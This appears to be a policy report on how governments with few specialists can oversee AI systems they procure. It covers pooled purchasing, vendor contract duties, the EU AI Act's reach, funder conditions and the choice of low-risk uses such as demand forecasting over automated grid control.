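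Pooled purchasing makes buying easier for small health ministries. The Stop TB Partnership, an international alliance hosted by the United Nations, runs the Global Drug Facility, which supplies tuberculosis medicines and equipment to many governments. Its catalogue includes X-ray software, so a ministry can see the available products and their prices and doesn't have to negotiate alone with a company in Seoul or Mumbai. A buyer that places orders for many countries could also insist on notice of updates, which a ministry buying 20 licences probably could not.

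Tuberculosis is an unusually favourable case because a laboratory test can settle whether the software was right about a patient. There is no equally good way to check a prediction that a child will suffer abuse. Tuberculosis also looks similar enough across countries that a Kenyan buyer can learn something from Bangladeshi images, whereas she would learn very little about Kenya from a model of household income in Bangladesh.

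### The AI bodies that exist

The African Union adopted a continental AI strategy in July 2024. It encourages members to develop skills, infrastructure and rules, but is not binding. A 2025 declaration announced a $60 billion fund, which Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe as aimed at infrastructure, talent and AI businesses. Smart Africa, an alliance of African governments and companies, has set up an Africa AI Council of ministers and outside experts to coordinate policy. The council could persuade governments to share testers, but it does no testing itself.

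The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) published a voluntary guide to AI governance and ethics in 2024 and extended it to generative AI in 2025. The guide includes a risk assessment template, which could save a small ministry from writing its own. Much of the practical experience behind the guide comes from Singapore, which has also released testing software that its neighbours can use for free.

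The UN General Assembly agreed in August 2025 to create a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments. The panel is to summarise research and has no power to inspect AI systems. On 23 November 2026 the Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

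| Body | Technical staff for examining systems | Legal power | Access to systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| African Union strategy | None of its own | None | None |
| Africa AI Council | None known | None; it advises | None |
| ASEAN guide | None of its own | None; it is voluntary | None |
| UN scientific panel | Experts who review research | None | None by right |
| Framework Guterres proposes | Not yet decided | Not yet decided | Not yet decided |
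| AI safety institutes | A few dozen each, on average | Varies by country | Some advanced models, often by agreement with companies |

The safety institutes come closest to having what an auditor needs, but Galdon Clavell and Magaard say their mandates do not cover monitoring after deployment. The African Medicines Agency may be more useful to a clinic, although it was not designed with AI in mind. Companies already send regulators detailed evidence to sell a medical product, and the agency has experts sworn in to read it.

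A year is very little time to reach a global agreement. The African Medicines Agency's treaty took almost three years to go from adoption to entry into force, even though it needed only 15 ratifications and had no powerful opponent. In September 2025, an American official told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI. Many of the vendors that low-capacity states depend on are American, so a framework without the United States would give investigators few new rights to the records they most need. Such a framework could still set common rules for reporting failures.

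### What neighbours can share

Product testing is a good candidate, because several countries often consider the same software. If *k* countries share a test that costs *C*, and each spends *L* on checking the product locally, then:

cost per country = *C* ÷ *k* + *L*

If a shared test costs $200,000 and each country's local checks cost $30,000, a country acting alone pays $230,000, while ten countries sharing the test pay $50,000 each. Adding members reduces only each country's share of the test, so the cost per country stays above $30,000. A country that skips the local checks saves $30,000 but learns only how the product worked for patients elsewhere.

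Testing language models also requires local material. In *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a brief for the Partnership on AI, Dias describes how researchers adapted an American-style test of social bias for India. They removed or rewrote questions that did not fit, had people check the questions for relevance, translated them into seven languages and checked the translations. They also had to devise new measures before testing could begin. Countries that share a language could split that work. For example, Kenya and Tanzania could build one set of medical questions in Kiswahili, though each would have to check the answers against its own treatment guidelines.

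Forensic skill, like crash investigation, is well suited to pooling because serious failures should be rare in any one country. A team that examines several a year will be better at it than one that waits a decade for its first. Sharing contract templates is even cheaper, since a lawyer has to draft a clause on access to logs only once and each government can adapt it to its own law. None of this requires a treaty. ZaZiBoNa's four founders began with an agreement between regulators, which ministers endorsed the following year.

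ZaZiBoNa also avoids some of the trouble with dues, because countries contribute by hosting meetings and lending staff. But Zimbabwe does much of the coordination, and the scheme would suffer if Zimbabwe's regulator needed those staff back. In East Africa, Tanzania leads the review of every joint application. An AI testing group would probably depend on Kenya, Nigeria or South Africa in the same way. Smaller members may accept that if they can read the full reports and choose a different reviewer when a company from the leading country made the product.

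Relying on others also spreads their mistakes. Aviation authorities around the world accepted the Boeing 737 MAX largely because the American regulator had certified it, so they missed the same problems it did. But after the second crash, China and several other countries grounded the aircraft before the United States did, which they could do because they had kept the power to act on their own.

For AI, that power has to stay close to the service. A regional laboratory in Nairobi cannot tell a nurse in Malawi whether to believe today's score, and it won't notice that her clinic has a new X-ray machine. It also can't decide how many missed cases a country should accept to save money, because voters can't remove its staff. If a regional body had examined Kenya's premium formula in 2024, it might well have reached the same conclusion as the government's consultants. The government would still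 have decided whether to launch, though a published regional opinion would have been harder to ignore than a confidential report.

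## What can be required of vendors and funders?

Even a shared team of testers could examine only a few systems a year. A government short of specialists should therefore start with duties that a vendor can't neglect without someone noticing, and rely less on those that an expert has to verify. The government can write these duties into a contract or a law, or a funder can make them a condition of funding.

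### Duties that largely enforce themselves

Logs are the simplest example. If the system copies every input, output and version number to a state server as it works, an investigator doesn't have to ask the vendor for them later. A clerk can check compliance by counting, because a port that processed 3,000 declarations in a day should have 3,000 entries. Each entry can also carry a short code computed from the previous entry, so that changing an old entry breaks every later code and reveals the tampering. The state must still protect the logs, which in a clinic would contain patients' records.

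An off switch lets the deployer stop the system while the service continues. Staff can test it by switching the system off for a morning every few months, which would also show whether they still know how to work without it. It would also be useful to require the vendor to go back to an earlier version if the current one malfunctions. Model terms drafted by the Society for Computers & Law, a British professional body, include this requirement, according to Sanchez-Graells in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*.

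Under an escrow agreement, the vendor deposits its code, data and instructions with a third party, which releases them to the state if the vendor goes bankrupt, withdraws the product or breaks the contract. The deposit may be incomplete or years out of date, so the state should pay someone to rebuild the system from it at least once. AI companies are very unlikely to deposit their leading language models, so a health ministry that uses one could instead ask for a version that won't change and a year's notice before the company withdraws it.

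Withholding payment until the system passes local tests takes more preparation, because someone has to design the test. But a small test can be enough to detect a large fault. Kenya's premium formula overestimated consumption for 80 per cent of the poorest households. Suppose the contract had required a test on 50 households chosen at random from this poorest group, and had allowed at most 30 overestimates. A formula with Kenya's error rate would pass less than once in 1,000 attempts. One that overestimated and underestimated equally often would fail about 6 per cent of the time, and the vendor could then ask for a larger sample. The main expense would be measuring what the 50 households really consume.

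| Duty | Kenya's premium formula | Ghana's customs system |
|---|---|---|
| Logs stored with the state | Auditors could have measured errors sooner, but premiums would have been the same | Auditors could have counted how often officers lowered a value |
| Off switch | Little change, since the government could already have charged everyone the minimum | Officers could have valued goods by the legal methods alone, if managers had allowed it |
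| Escrow | Changing supplier would have been easier, but premiums would have been the same | Unclear while the contract is secret |
| Payment after local tests | A failed test would have given the government a reason to delay | Tests on goods of known price could have exposed false flags before the national launch |

The requirement in the last row comes closest to changing what happened, but a deployer can always waive a condition in its own contract. The consultants' report on Kenya's formula was in effect a failed test, and the government launched the scheme anyway. In Ghana, a government directive stopped officers from going below the system's value, and no duty on the vendor would have prevented that. The test would have had more force if a law had required the government to publish the result before launch, or if a funder or parliament had controlled the money.

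### Reports, assessments and certificates

Vendors can easily produce a bias report that reveals little, because they choose the groups to compare, the data and the measure of error. The child-welfare model's impressive ranking score, for example, did not show how many cases the model missed. A buyer would have to know which figure was left out to ask for it.

Risk assessments have a similar problem because the vendor usually decides which risks are tolerable. Even the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), which favour the buyer in most respects, let the supplier judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The supplier also carries out the required conformity assessment by checking its own quality system and documents, and whether the two match.

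Certificates seem more independent, but the buyer has to know what they cover. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, applies to an organisation's procedures and paperwork. Galdon Clavell and Magaard point out that it doesn't certify how any deployed system behaves. Nearly all the recognised bodies that accredit its certifiers are in the Global North.

A state can make such documents more reliable without checking them all. If a vendor saves an amount *S* by inventing a test result, and loses *F* if someone finds out, cheating doesn't pay when:

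chance of a check × *F* > *S*

If *S* is $50,000 and *F* is $600,000, checking one report in ten is enough. This holds if the checker can recognise a false report and the government will collect the penalty. A regional team could do the checking. Collecting the penalty is harder when the service depends on the vendor.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, imposes the best-known legal duties on AI vendors. The heaviest apply to high-risk systems, including those that determine eligibility for public benefits, price health insurance, sort emergency patients or keep critical infrastructure safe. Vendors of these systems must manage risks and data, document the system, provide for human oversight and monitor performance after sale, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026).

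The vendor must write instructions that explain the system's accuracy and limits. It must design the system to record events automatically and to let a person understand, override or stop it. The vendor must keep the logs it controls for at least six months and report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days. For most stand-alone systems the vendor assesses its own compliance, so how well these rules work depends largely on whether a regulator checks.

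The EU has postponed most of these duties. An amendment in force since late July moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the National Law Review gives the new date as 2 August 2028. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that the technical standards, assessment systems and official guidelines were unfinished. Governments were also late in designating the authorities that will enforce the Act. Only nine of the 27 member states had fully done so by June 2026, Forkast reports.

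The EU AI Act gives buyers outside the EU little direct protection. It covers vendors that place systems on the EU market, wherever the vendors are based, and systems whose output is used in the EU, such as an online learning platform with European users (Holland & Knight, 2026). Lawyers still disagree about the output test, and Slaughter and May's *EU AI Act provider briefing* (2026) calls the line between intended and incidental use in the EU uncertain. The affected people the Act mentions are those located in the EU, and *The Long-Arm Statute of the AI-Act and What to Do With It* argues that even their presence doesn't by itself bring a system under the Act.

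Truedare, the vendor of Ghana's customs system, is registered in Cyprus, an EU country, but the EU AI Act doesn't help Ghanaian importers, because a company that sells a system only to Ghana has not placed it on the EU market. Even a European customs service might not get the Act's high-risk protections, because the preamble excludes systems for the administrative work of tax and customs authorities from the high-risk law-enforcement category. Vendors must report incidents to the member state where they happened, so a failure in Accra would not be reported to any European regulator.

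Other countries may benefit indirectly. A company that sells the same clinic tool in Portugal and Zambia, for example, will have to write the documents and build the logs for its Portuguese customers, and can give Zambia both at little extra cost. Zambia would have to ask for them in its contract. It should also check that it is buying the same version, and remember that any accuracy figures may come from European patients.

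Copying the Act into national law would be harder. Kaminski (2025), in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, describes hard law built around a "softer belly" of technical standards, and warns that the Act is "not well-designed to be exported". A country that copied the text would take on duties whose details European standards bodies have yet to settle. It would also need regulators that most EU members have not fully designated.

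### AI laws in poorer countries

A few middle-income countries have passed binding laws anyway. Peru adopted one in 2023 and issued detailed regulations in September 2025, which it is phasing in by sector. Vilas Dhar, in his foreword to the index by Adams and colleagues, calls the Peruvian law one of the most comprehensive in the Global South. Vietnam's parliament passed an AI law in December 2025, which took effect in March 2026. It sorts systems by risk and requires vendors of high-risk systems to assess their conformity and report serious incidents.

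These laws are too new to show whether a regulator with few specialists can enforce them against a foreign company. They are also unusual. Dhar writes that the EU Act alone accounts for about two-thirds of the enforceable protections that countries gained between the index's two editions. Dias, who interviewed 20 practitioners in Africa, Asia and Latin America, lists fear of diplomatic backlash among the obstacles to checking AI there. A small country may hesitate to penalise an American or Chinese company if it relies on that company's government for trade or aid.

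### Contract terms a government can copy

A buyer can set requirements in a contract without a new regulator, and the contract can include systems that the law doesn't cover. The Commission's model clauses let the buyer include an algorithm that doesn't qualify as AI under the Act. This would be useful for a plain regression like Kenya's, which may not legally count as AI.

The clauses give the buyer rights based on several of the Act's ideas. The supplier must test the system in the buyer's environment if the buyer asks. It must keep logs for the whole contract and hand them over at the end, although real-time access is optional. Staff must be able to disregard or reverse an output and stop the system safely. The supplier must return the buyer's data in a common file format of the buyer's choice. The buyer may audit once a year and after any substantial modification, and may publish the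 conclusions. If the supplier doesn't repair the defects in time, it is in default.

A thinly staffed buyer would need to change some of these terms. Logs handed over only at the end of a five-year contract don't help someone investigating a death in its second year, so the optional clause on real-time access should be compulsory. The buyer also pays for its auditor and compensates the supplier for taking part, unless the audit finds a breach, so a ministry with no audit budget would probably never use its right to audit. It could ask bidders to include the cost of one independent audit a year in their price, and choose the auditor itself.

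The larger problem is that the form leaves the difficult terms blank. The clauses require an "appropriate level of accuracy" and refer to an annex for the figures, but the annex contains only an instruction to describe them. Sanchez-Graells, a scholar of procurement law, calls the clauses a skeleton of things to think about and argues that public buyers need a library of worked-out options. He also warns about promises to follow "good industry practice". A supplier can accept wording that favours the customer and then weaken it through the technical definition, and a ministry without specialists is the least likely to notice.

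Filling in the annex requires knowledge of the service as much as knowledge of statistics. For Kenya's formula, it might have read, "Among 200 households in the poorest fifth, with consumption measured by the statistics bureau, no more than 20 may be overcharged by more than KSh 100 a month." A health economist could write that sentence without knowing how the model works.

Chile offers more help with the decisions that come before the contract. Its state purchasing agency, ChileCompra, updated its directive on data science and AI projects on 12 March 2026. The directive advises agencies to form a team with several kinds of expertise and complete ethical, legal and technical assessments before inviting bids, according to the OECD's *Public Procurement Directive No. 44/2026 for Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Projects* (2026). The directive also suggests clauses on algorithmic audits,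 data protection and security. It is not binding, and the OECD reports mostly expected rather than observed results. Chile has also had standard tender terms since 2022. They set ethical requirements for suppliers bidding to sell the state predictive models or fraud detection, according to the OECD's *Formato tipo de bases administrativas para la adquisición de proyectos*.

Chile's experience with voluntary rules is discouraging. When its transparency council asked public bodies about their automated decision systems, nine said they used them, but six of those had not added the section on algorithms that the council recommends for their websites (Consejo para la Transparencia, *Evaluación de Transparencia Algorítmica*, 2026). Publishing a short description is much easier than auditing a supplier, and Chile has more skilled officials than most of the governments that might copy its directive.

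### Conditions on the money

Funders can impose terms that a ministry would struggle to obtain or might prefer to waive. Galdon Clavell and Magaard estimate that dedicated funding for AI in development totals $350 million to $600 million a year, most of it from about a dozen institutions. To their knowledge, none of these institutions makes independent evaluation a binding condition of funding. They say the same of three large new initiatives, including the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation's $73.5 million programme. Dhar, who heads that foundation, urges funders in his foreword to pay for audits and oversight bodies.

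No funder is known to require an outsider to examine a working system, but funders rarely publish their grant agreements, and one of them may contain such a condition. The nearest known practice is at the Inter-American Development Bank, which took an ethics screening that Eticas had carried out in 2020 and made it a standing internal tool. The bank uses it to screen its own projects, which falls short of requiring an outside examination.

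Galdon Clavell and Magaard also say that the World Bank's environmental and social framework, adopted in 2016 with ten standards for borrowers, does not mention AI. The Bank's newest rules do not appear to address AI either. Its *Environmental and Social Directive/Procedure for Investment Project Financing* (2026), in effect since 15 January, does not mention AI or algorithms in its instructions on screening projects and reviewing their risks.

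The Bank could still apply those instructions to an algorithm. Its staff must consider risks to disadvantaged or vulnerable people, which includes poor families whose benefits depend on a formula. The Bank and the borrower also agree on a plan of commitments that forms part of the loan's legal terms. That plan could include a requirement to publish error rates without any change to the framework. However, the borrower carries out the assessment and the Bank reviews it, so a ministry with no statisticians would be assessing its own system. The directive allows Bank staff to help, but they would need the right skills. The Bank describes the directive as interim and plans to revise it, and the revision could name AI explicitly.

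Galdon Clavell and Magaard propose five conditions for any grant, loan or public budget that pays for AI:

- An independent evaluator examines the system from design through use, in proportion to its power over people, and the deployment budget pays for this.
- The evaluation measures what happens to people, with help from affected communities and local experts.
- Funders add AI risks to the checks they already make on grantees and to their existing impact evaluations.
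- The contract secures publication before anyone knows what the findings are.
- Funders pay for open tests and data that work with any company's model.

They add that people in the regions where the systems run should have the skills to evaluate them. The publication condition would most clearly have changed a known case, because the report on the child-welfare model has been unpublished since 2020. The first condition looks affordable. If 5 per cent of the estimated funding went to evaluation, and each evaluation cost $200,000 (an invented figure), funders could pay for about 90 to 150 a year, far more than the handful published so far.

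### Do funding conditions work?

The usual precedent is the Equator Principles, which ten banks adopted in 2003 and more than 120 institutions now follow. A borrower seeking a loan for a dam or a mine must assess the environmental and social harm the project could cause. For the riskiest projects, a consultant independent of the borrower reviews the assessment. The borrower then agrees in the loan contract to carry out a plan to prevent and repair the harm, and failing to do so can put the loan at risk.

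Galdon Clavell and Magaard credit the principles with building an assessment profession in developing countries, but they don't test this claim, and a larger profession could produce more reports without reducing harm. In a 2007 comparison of banks, Scholtens and Dam found that those using the principles had better-rated social policies. But responsible banks may have been more likely to adopt the principles, and the comparison did not measure what happened around the dams. The principles also apply to project loans of at least $10 million, which is more than many AI systems cost.

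The World Bank's safeguards have a mixed record. In 2015 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists estimated that Bank projects had forced about 3.4 million people from their homes or livelihoods over a decade, despite rules on resettlement. The Bank admitted that it had not tracked these people properly. Later that year it cancelled a road project in Uganda after residents complained that workers had sexually abused girls. The complaint reached an inspection panel that could investigate the Bank itself, and this was probably as important as the written standard. The Bank's private-sector branches released their first framework for addressing harm from their projects only in May 2025, according to Accountability Counsel's *World Bank launches historic framework addressing harms from development projects* (2025).

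A funder could cheaply require an AI vendor to register its accuracy target and test population before a pilot begins. Leading medical journals adopted a similar rule in 2005, when they stopped publishing trials that researchers had not registered in advance. Registrations on the main American database tripled within two years. Kaplan and Irvin examined large, publicly funded American heart trials and found that 57 per cent reported a benefit before registration became standard, compared with 8 per cent afterwards. Registration made it harder for researchers to choose a flattering outcome after seeing the results, but it may not explain the whole fall, because other research practices changed over the same period.

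Similarly, Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that compliance with rules on free access to research papers passed 80 per cent once funders made grant payments depend on it. In both cases, someone outside the project could easily check whether the entry or the paper was online, and withhold something the researchers wanted if it was not. A funder cannot check compliance with a condition as vague as "use AI responsibly".

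### Small markets, higher prices and foreign conditions

A small country may be unable to impose any of this alone. Galdon Clavell and Magaard write that where a country hosts none of the computers and provides little of a vendor's income, it may have nobody to hold responsible. A vendor will refuse a duty that costs more than the contract is worth. If meeting a set of terms costs the vendor *K* once, and each country's contract brings a profit of *π*, the vendor gains by accepting only if the number of countries is above:

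*K* ÷ *π*

If meeting the terms costs a vendor $500,000 and each contract earns it $100,000, the vendor would turn away one country but gain from accepting six that ask for the same terms. Adding another country would then cost the vendor almost nothing, because it has already built the logs and written the documents. The countries only need to agree on identical terms and refuse to undercut one another, which they can do without buying through one agency.

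Joint purchasing goes further, and it suits products that many countries use unchanged, like the X-ray software sold through the Global Drug Facility, but it is poorly suited to a benefits formula built on one country's household survey. If six countries share one supplier, a bad update could harm patients in all six at once, and the supplier would be harder to replace. The group could reduce these risks by approving two suppliers and requiring both to use the same data format.

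These duties would probably raise prices. Storing logs and documenting an existing system are fairly cheap, while a new clinical test or a local engineer on call costs much more. The Commission's clauses allow no extra fee for most of the supplier's duties, but bidders can raise the main price instead. The World Privacy Forum (2024) describes a technology manager at Chile's social security regulator who has to weigh legal and ethical requirements against cost and competition between bidders.

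Some vendors would leave, and how much that matters depends on what they offered. A health ministry can do without a company that won't let it keep records of the advice given to its patients, as long as another tool or a nurse can take over. If the only tool available is free and helps clinics with no doctor, the ministry should probably demand only those records, a fixed version of the tool and notice before withdrawal.

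When foreign funders set conditions, officials may work to satisfy the funder and neglect the people who use the service. They may also produce the required reports without changing anything, as governments have done with many earlier reforms. Funders also have reasons to want a project to look successful. A funder can limit these problems by requiring measurement and publication while leaving the decision about the system to the government. The evaluator should send its report to the national audit office and parliament on the day the funder receives it, in a language local journalists can read.

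Donors can also set conditions only on what they pay for. American aid supported some of the early design work on Kenya's premium formula, and a condition on that aid could have required the error rates to be published. But the consortium that runs the wider system recovers its costs from members' contributions and medical claims, and Ghana's government says it is paying for the customs system itself. For those contracts, only Kenya's and Ghana's parliaments, courts and audit offices could have insisted on the same terms.

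## Which systems can a thinly staffed state safely run?

A government that cannot adequately oversee a system can choose one that needs less oversight. Choosing such a system takes less expertise than an audit, because most of the questions are about the service rather than the model. For example, a district health officer who has never built a model can say whether a clinic would stay open if its software failed.

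### What makes a system easier to oversee

Oversight is easiest when staff can compare a system's output with what later happened. A clerk can record a forecast of tomorrow's electricity demand and check it against actual demand tomorrow night, but it may never become clear whether a prediction of child abuse was right.

Errors should also be reversible. An agency can refund an overcharged premium, although the refund may come too late for a family that went without treatment. A system that advises a person is safer than one that decides alone, although the person will miss some errors because of automation bias. If a system's effects are slow, staff have time to notice a problem. The service should also be able to run without the system.

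A serious weakness in one respect can cancel strengths in the others. A system that only gives advice is in practice making the decision if its operator has two seconds to respond. Kenya's premium formula takes effect slowly, overcharges can be refunded, and the minimum premium is an easy fallback. But the Social Health Authority doesn't know what informal households live on, so it can't tell which premiums are wrong.

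### Forecasts and leaks, switches and chlorine

Operational technology is the equipment utilities use to monitor and control pumps, valves and circuit breakers. The table compares four uses of AI in power and water.

| Use | Can staff check it? | Can they undo an error? | How fast can harm follow? | What could replace it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand forecast | Yes, against the next day's meter readings | Usually, by starting another generator | Hours | Last week's demand |
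| Leak detection | Partly; digging confirms a leak but does not reveal missed ones | Yes, by filling the hole | Days or weeks | Night flow readings and inspections |
| Automatic switching of power lines | Often only after a fault | Not if the blackout spreads | Seconds | Fixed-rule relays |
| Automatic chlorine dosing | Yes, if someone tests the water | Not for people who have drunk it | Hours or days | A fixed-rule controller and hand tests |

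Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025), at Idaho National Laboratory in the United States, reached a similar order for electricity in *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*. They considered how far an outage could spread, how long it could last, and whether people could die if an AI system failed or someone attacked it. They ranked predicting maintenance needs lowest, locating faults moderate to high, and autonomous control of the grid highest. The rankings are judgments, and the researchers warn that a use could rank differently at another utility.

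Simple controllers have automated switching and dosing for decades without AI, by following rules that an engineer can read. A utility therefore has to ask whether a model that learns from data would improve on these controllers enough to justify the extra work of overseeing it. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the American cybersecurity agency wrote with counterparts in six other countries, recommends that utilities ask this first and that they also consider whether they have the capacity to maintain an AI system.

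The guidance advises limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved in the decision, and says language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". Models have improved a lot in the year since, but they can still give different answers to the same question. This makes them hard to certify for a job where one wrong answer could poison a town.

A utility that does automate dosing can put a simple device between the AI and the pump to block any dose outside fixed limits. Two engineers could test the device thoroughly even if they could not test the model. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) cites an international technical report that discusses this kind of non-AI protection around AI-controlled equipment.

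Some utilities may acquire AI without choosing it, because manufacturers now build it into their devices. CISA recommends contracts that require vendors to disclose AI features and let the operator turn them off. Stewart and colleagues note that small utilities often lack the bargaining power to get a product changed, so they may need to buy jointly or choose a simpler device.

### Why normal days are poor training for a blackout

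Suppose three power lines each carry 90 megawatts and can carry at most 120. If one fails, the other two must carry 135 each. Both overload and their protection disconnects them, so a single fault blacks out the whole area. A model trained only on days when all three lines worked would have learned that small increases in flow do no harm. It would have no data on how losing one line brings down the others.

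Utilities may have no records of such an event. If a type of failure happens on average *r* times a year, independently each time, and the utility has *T* years of data, then:

chance that the data contain no example = e^(−*rT*)

If a failure happens once a decade on average, five years of data have a 61 per cent chance of containing no example of it. Stewart and colleagues say that even a dozen transformer failures may be too few to train a model to predict the next one. Engineers can simulate more faults, but a simulator leaves out any fault its designers didn't anticipate.

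Large failures are common in some countries. Nigeria's national grid collapsed about a dozen times in 2024. But a model would need detailed measurements from the seconds before each collapse, and a grid that fails often is less likely to have working sensors everywhere they are needed.

Sharma and Pursiainen argue that more advanced AI will not remove the problem, because surprise is inherent in systems that depend on one another. A power failure can stop the phone network, for example, which then slows the repair crews. But their paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, so it can't support a claim this strong. A future model might, for instance, use the physics of the grid to reason about an unfamiliar failure. They also accept that people cope badly with crises, since stress narrows attention and increases errors. They would still keep people in charge because they think people are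 good at interpreting unfamiliar situations and weighing one harm against another, such as when deciding whether to cut off a hospital or a water plant.

### Whether anyone can still run it by hand

CISA warns that utility staff who rely on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. The agency recommends training them to check the AI against other evidence, such as a separate temperature or vibration sensor and their own senses.

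Many operators already have limited capacity to fall back on manual operation. The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026) describes a survey by the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation. Only 15 per cent of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations for more than 48 hours. An industry coalition cited the figure in a report calling for more security funding. The figure relies on respondents' own estimates, which may be optimistic because few organisations test manual operation for that long.

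Utilities with little automation may have an advantage here, because their staff still open valves and start generators themselves. They would lose it gradually if they automated those jobs and did not replace the people who retired. Regular shifts without the AI would keep staff in practice but would be somewhat less efficient.

### A utility with two engineers

Suppose a small island utility has five 4-megawatt diesel generators, all running at full output on a hot evening. Operators staff the control room day and night, but only two engineers could diagnose a software fault. A vendor offers the utility two products. One forecasts the next day's demand, so operators know how many generators to prepare. The other automates load-shedding, which means disconnecting neighbourhoods when supply falls short.

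If one generator fails, the remaining four can supply only 16 of the 20 megawatts that customers are using. The generators slow down, and the frequency of the current drops from its normal 50 hertz. At first, before any controls respond:

fall in frequency per second ≈ *f* × *d* ÷ (2 × *H*)

Here *f* is the normal frequency and *d* is the shortfall as a share of the remaining generators' capacity, which is 0.25. *H* is the number of seconds the energy stored in the spinning machines could supply their full output. If *H* is 2.5, a value chosen for illustration, the frequency falls by 2.5 hertz in one second. If the generators disconnect at 47.5 hertz to protect themselves, the operators have one second to prevent a total blackout.

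No one could approve a decision in that time. Sharma and Pursiainen therefore accept full automation for stopping cascading electrical failures, provided that designers build in safeguards. Under-frequency relays can do this without AI. Each one disconnects a neighbourhood when the grid's frequency falls below a set level, and an engineer can test it by feeding it a false signal. An AI system might choose more precisely, cutting off 4 megawatts where the relays would cut off 5 and sparing the clinic. But the two engineers could understand and maintain the relays.

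| Requirement | Advisory forecast | AI load-shedding |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | One engineer for part of each morning | At least five engineers, so that one is always on duty |
| Tests | Three months alongside the current method | Hundreds of simulated faults, then trials on equipment disconnected from the grid |
| Fallback | Last week's demand, plus a spare generator | Relays that work even if the AI fails |
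| Link to the controls | None | Direct |

Covering all 168 hours of a week takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before holidays and illness. A utility with two engineers would cover less than half the week. Sharma and Pursiainen describe an arrangement in which a person supervises an automatic system and steps in if it goes wrong. When neither engineer was on duty, this utility's system would be fully automated, even if its manual required supervision.

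Testing the forecast is simple. Stewart and colleagues recommend running a new system for some months alongside the people who currently decide, without acting on its advice. The engineers could compare its daily error with the error from assuming that demand will match the same day last week. If the days were independent, a forecast no better than that assumption would have only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of having the smaller error on at least 60 of 90 days. The engineers should check holidays and the hottest evenings separately, because errors matter most then.

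Testing the load-shedding is much harder. To be 95 per cent confident that it fails in fewer than 1 per cent of emergencies, the engineers would need to see about 300 successes in a row. With ten real emergencies a year, that would take 30 years, so they would have to trust a simulator, probably the vendor's. Stewart and colleagues suggest, as an example, that a utility might automate a function once 99 per cent of the system's recommendations in a pilot are correct. At that accuracy, a system making 20 switching decisions a day would still make about 73 wrong ones a year.

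The forecast also doesn't need access to the controls. CISA prefers designs in which the utility sends data to the AI without giving it a standing connection back in. Greig (2026), in *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules*, reports attacks on hundreds of water systems in at least 12 American states. Many of the affected devices should not have been connected to the internet, and some had no password.

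This utility should probably buy the forecast and keep the relays. It could still use AI to suggest better relay settings twice a year, giving an engineer weeks to check each suggestion.

### What refusing costs

Rejecting an AI tool out of caution can also lead to deaths, because existing services make mistakes. A ministry should therefore compare a new tool with current practice. Penda Health's clinicians, for example, made fewer errors with an AI tool than without it. The ministry should also consider what else the same money would buy, such as another nurse.

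Stewart and colleagues rated the harm of doing without AI as well as the risk of using it. They rated that harm high for fault detection, because repairs would take longer, and low for predicting maintenance needs. They rated it only moderate for autonomous grid control, the most dangerous use. They also cite an American company, Entergy Louisiana, whose AI reportedly prevented 536 outages by predicting transformer failures and rerouting power. The company has smart meters across its network, which many poorer utilities lack.

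Testing a tool before launch can cost lives if the tool works and save them if it does not. If the test reliably finds a faulty tool, waiting for it saves lives on average when:

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *B* × *t*

Suppose a good tool would prevent 40 deaths a year (*B* = 40), a faulty one would cause 60 before anyone noticed (*H* = 60), and the test takes six months (*t* = 0.5 years). Waiting for the test is then worthwhile if *p*, the chance that the tool is faulty, is above 25 per cent.

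If the ministry checked outcomes every month and could stop a faulty tool after ten deaths, the threshold would rise to 67 per cent. A state that can measure harm and stop a tool quickly can therefore justify adopting it sooner than a state that can do neither, though patients in the second state may need the tool more. The second state could reduce the harm from waiting by starting in half its clinics, chosen at random, and comparing their outcomes with those in the other half.

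### Bangladesh's seven proposed bodies

Governments can also write laws that need more staff than they have. Bangladesh's draft AI policy proposes seven bodies. The interim government published it for comment on 28 January 2026, according to DigiBanglaTech's *Draft National AI Policy Released for Public Review and Feedback* (2026). In July, a minister in the new government said that Bangladesh was still preparing its policy (The Financial Express, 2026), so the final text may propose fewer bodies.

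According to Policy Magazine's *Bangladesh's AI Moment*, the country's draft AI plan relies throughout on a data authority that does not yet operate, and its oversight committee needs an Act of Parliament that nobody has drafted. Bangladesh's 2019–2020 AI strategy also had detailed plans, but almost none were carried out. Political upheaval explains part of that failure, and could disrupt a more modest plan too.

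Chowdhury and Das, the former civil servants who criticised the policy, do not want governments to wait, because people are already being harmed. They recommend one well-funded regulator with real authority, a focus on two or three sectors, government databases that can exchange information, and training for officials before an agency deploys AI. Connecting the databases and training officials could take years, so in practice these steps would delay some systems. They cite Rwanda as a country that concentrates on specific problems, such as access to health care, although its promised AI office had not opened either.

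Choosing simpler systems would also make a law easier to enforce. Bangladesh could let agencies register an advisory forecast on a one-page form and require full assessments only for systems that decide, act quickly or have no fallback. A dozen officials could then focus on the most dangerous systems and avoid the overload that has weakened other new agencies. But agencies would be tempted to describe every system as advisory, so they should have to report on the form how often staff reject the system's output. An inspector should visit any agency that reports almost no rejections.

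### Adopt early, start in the office, or stop?

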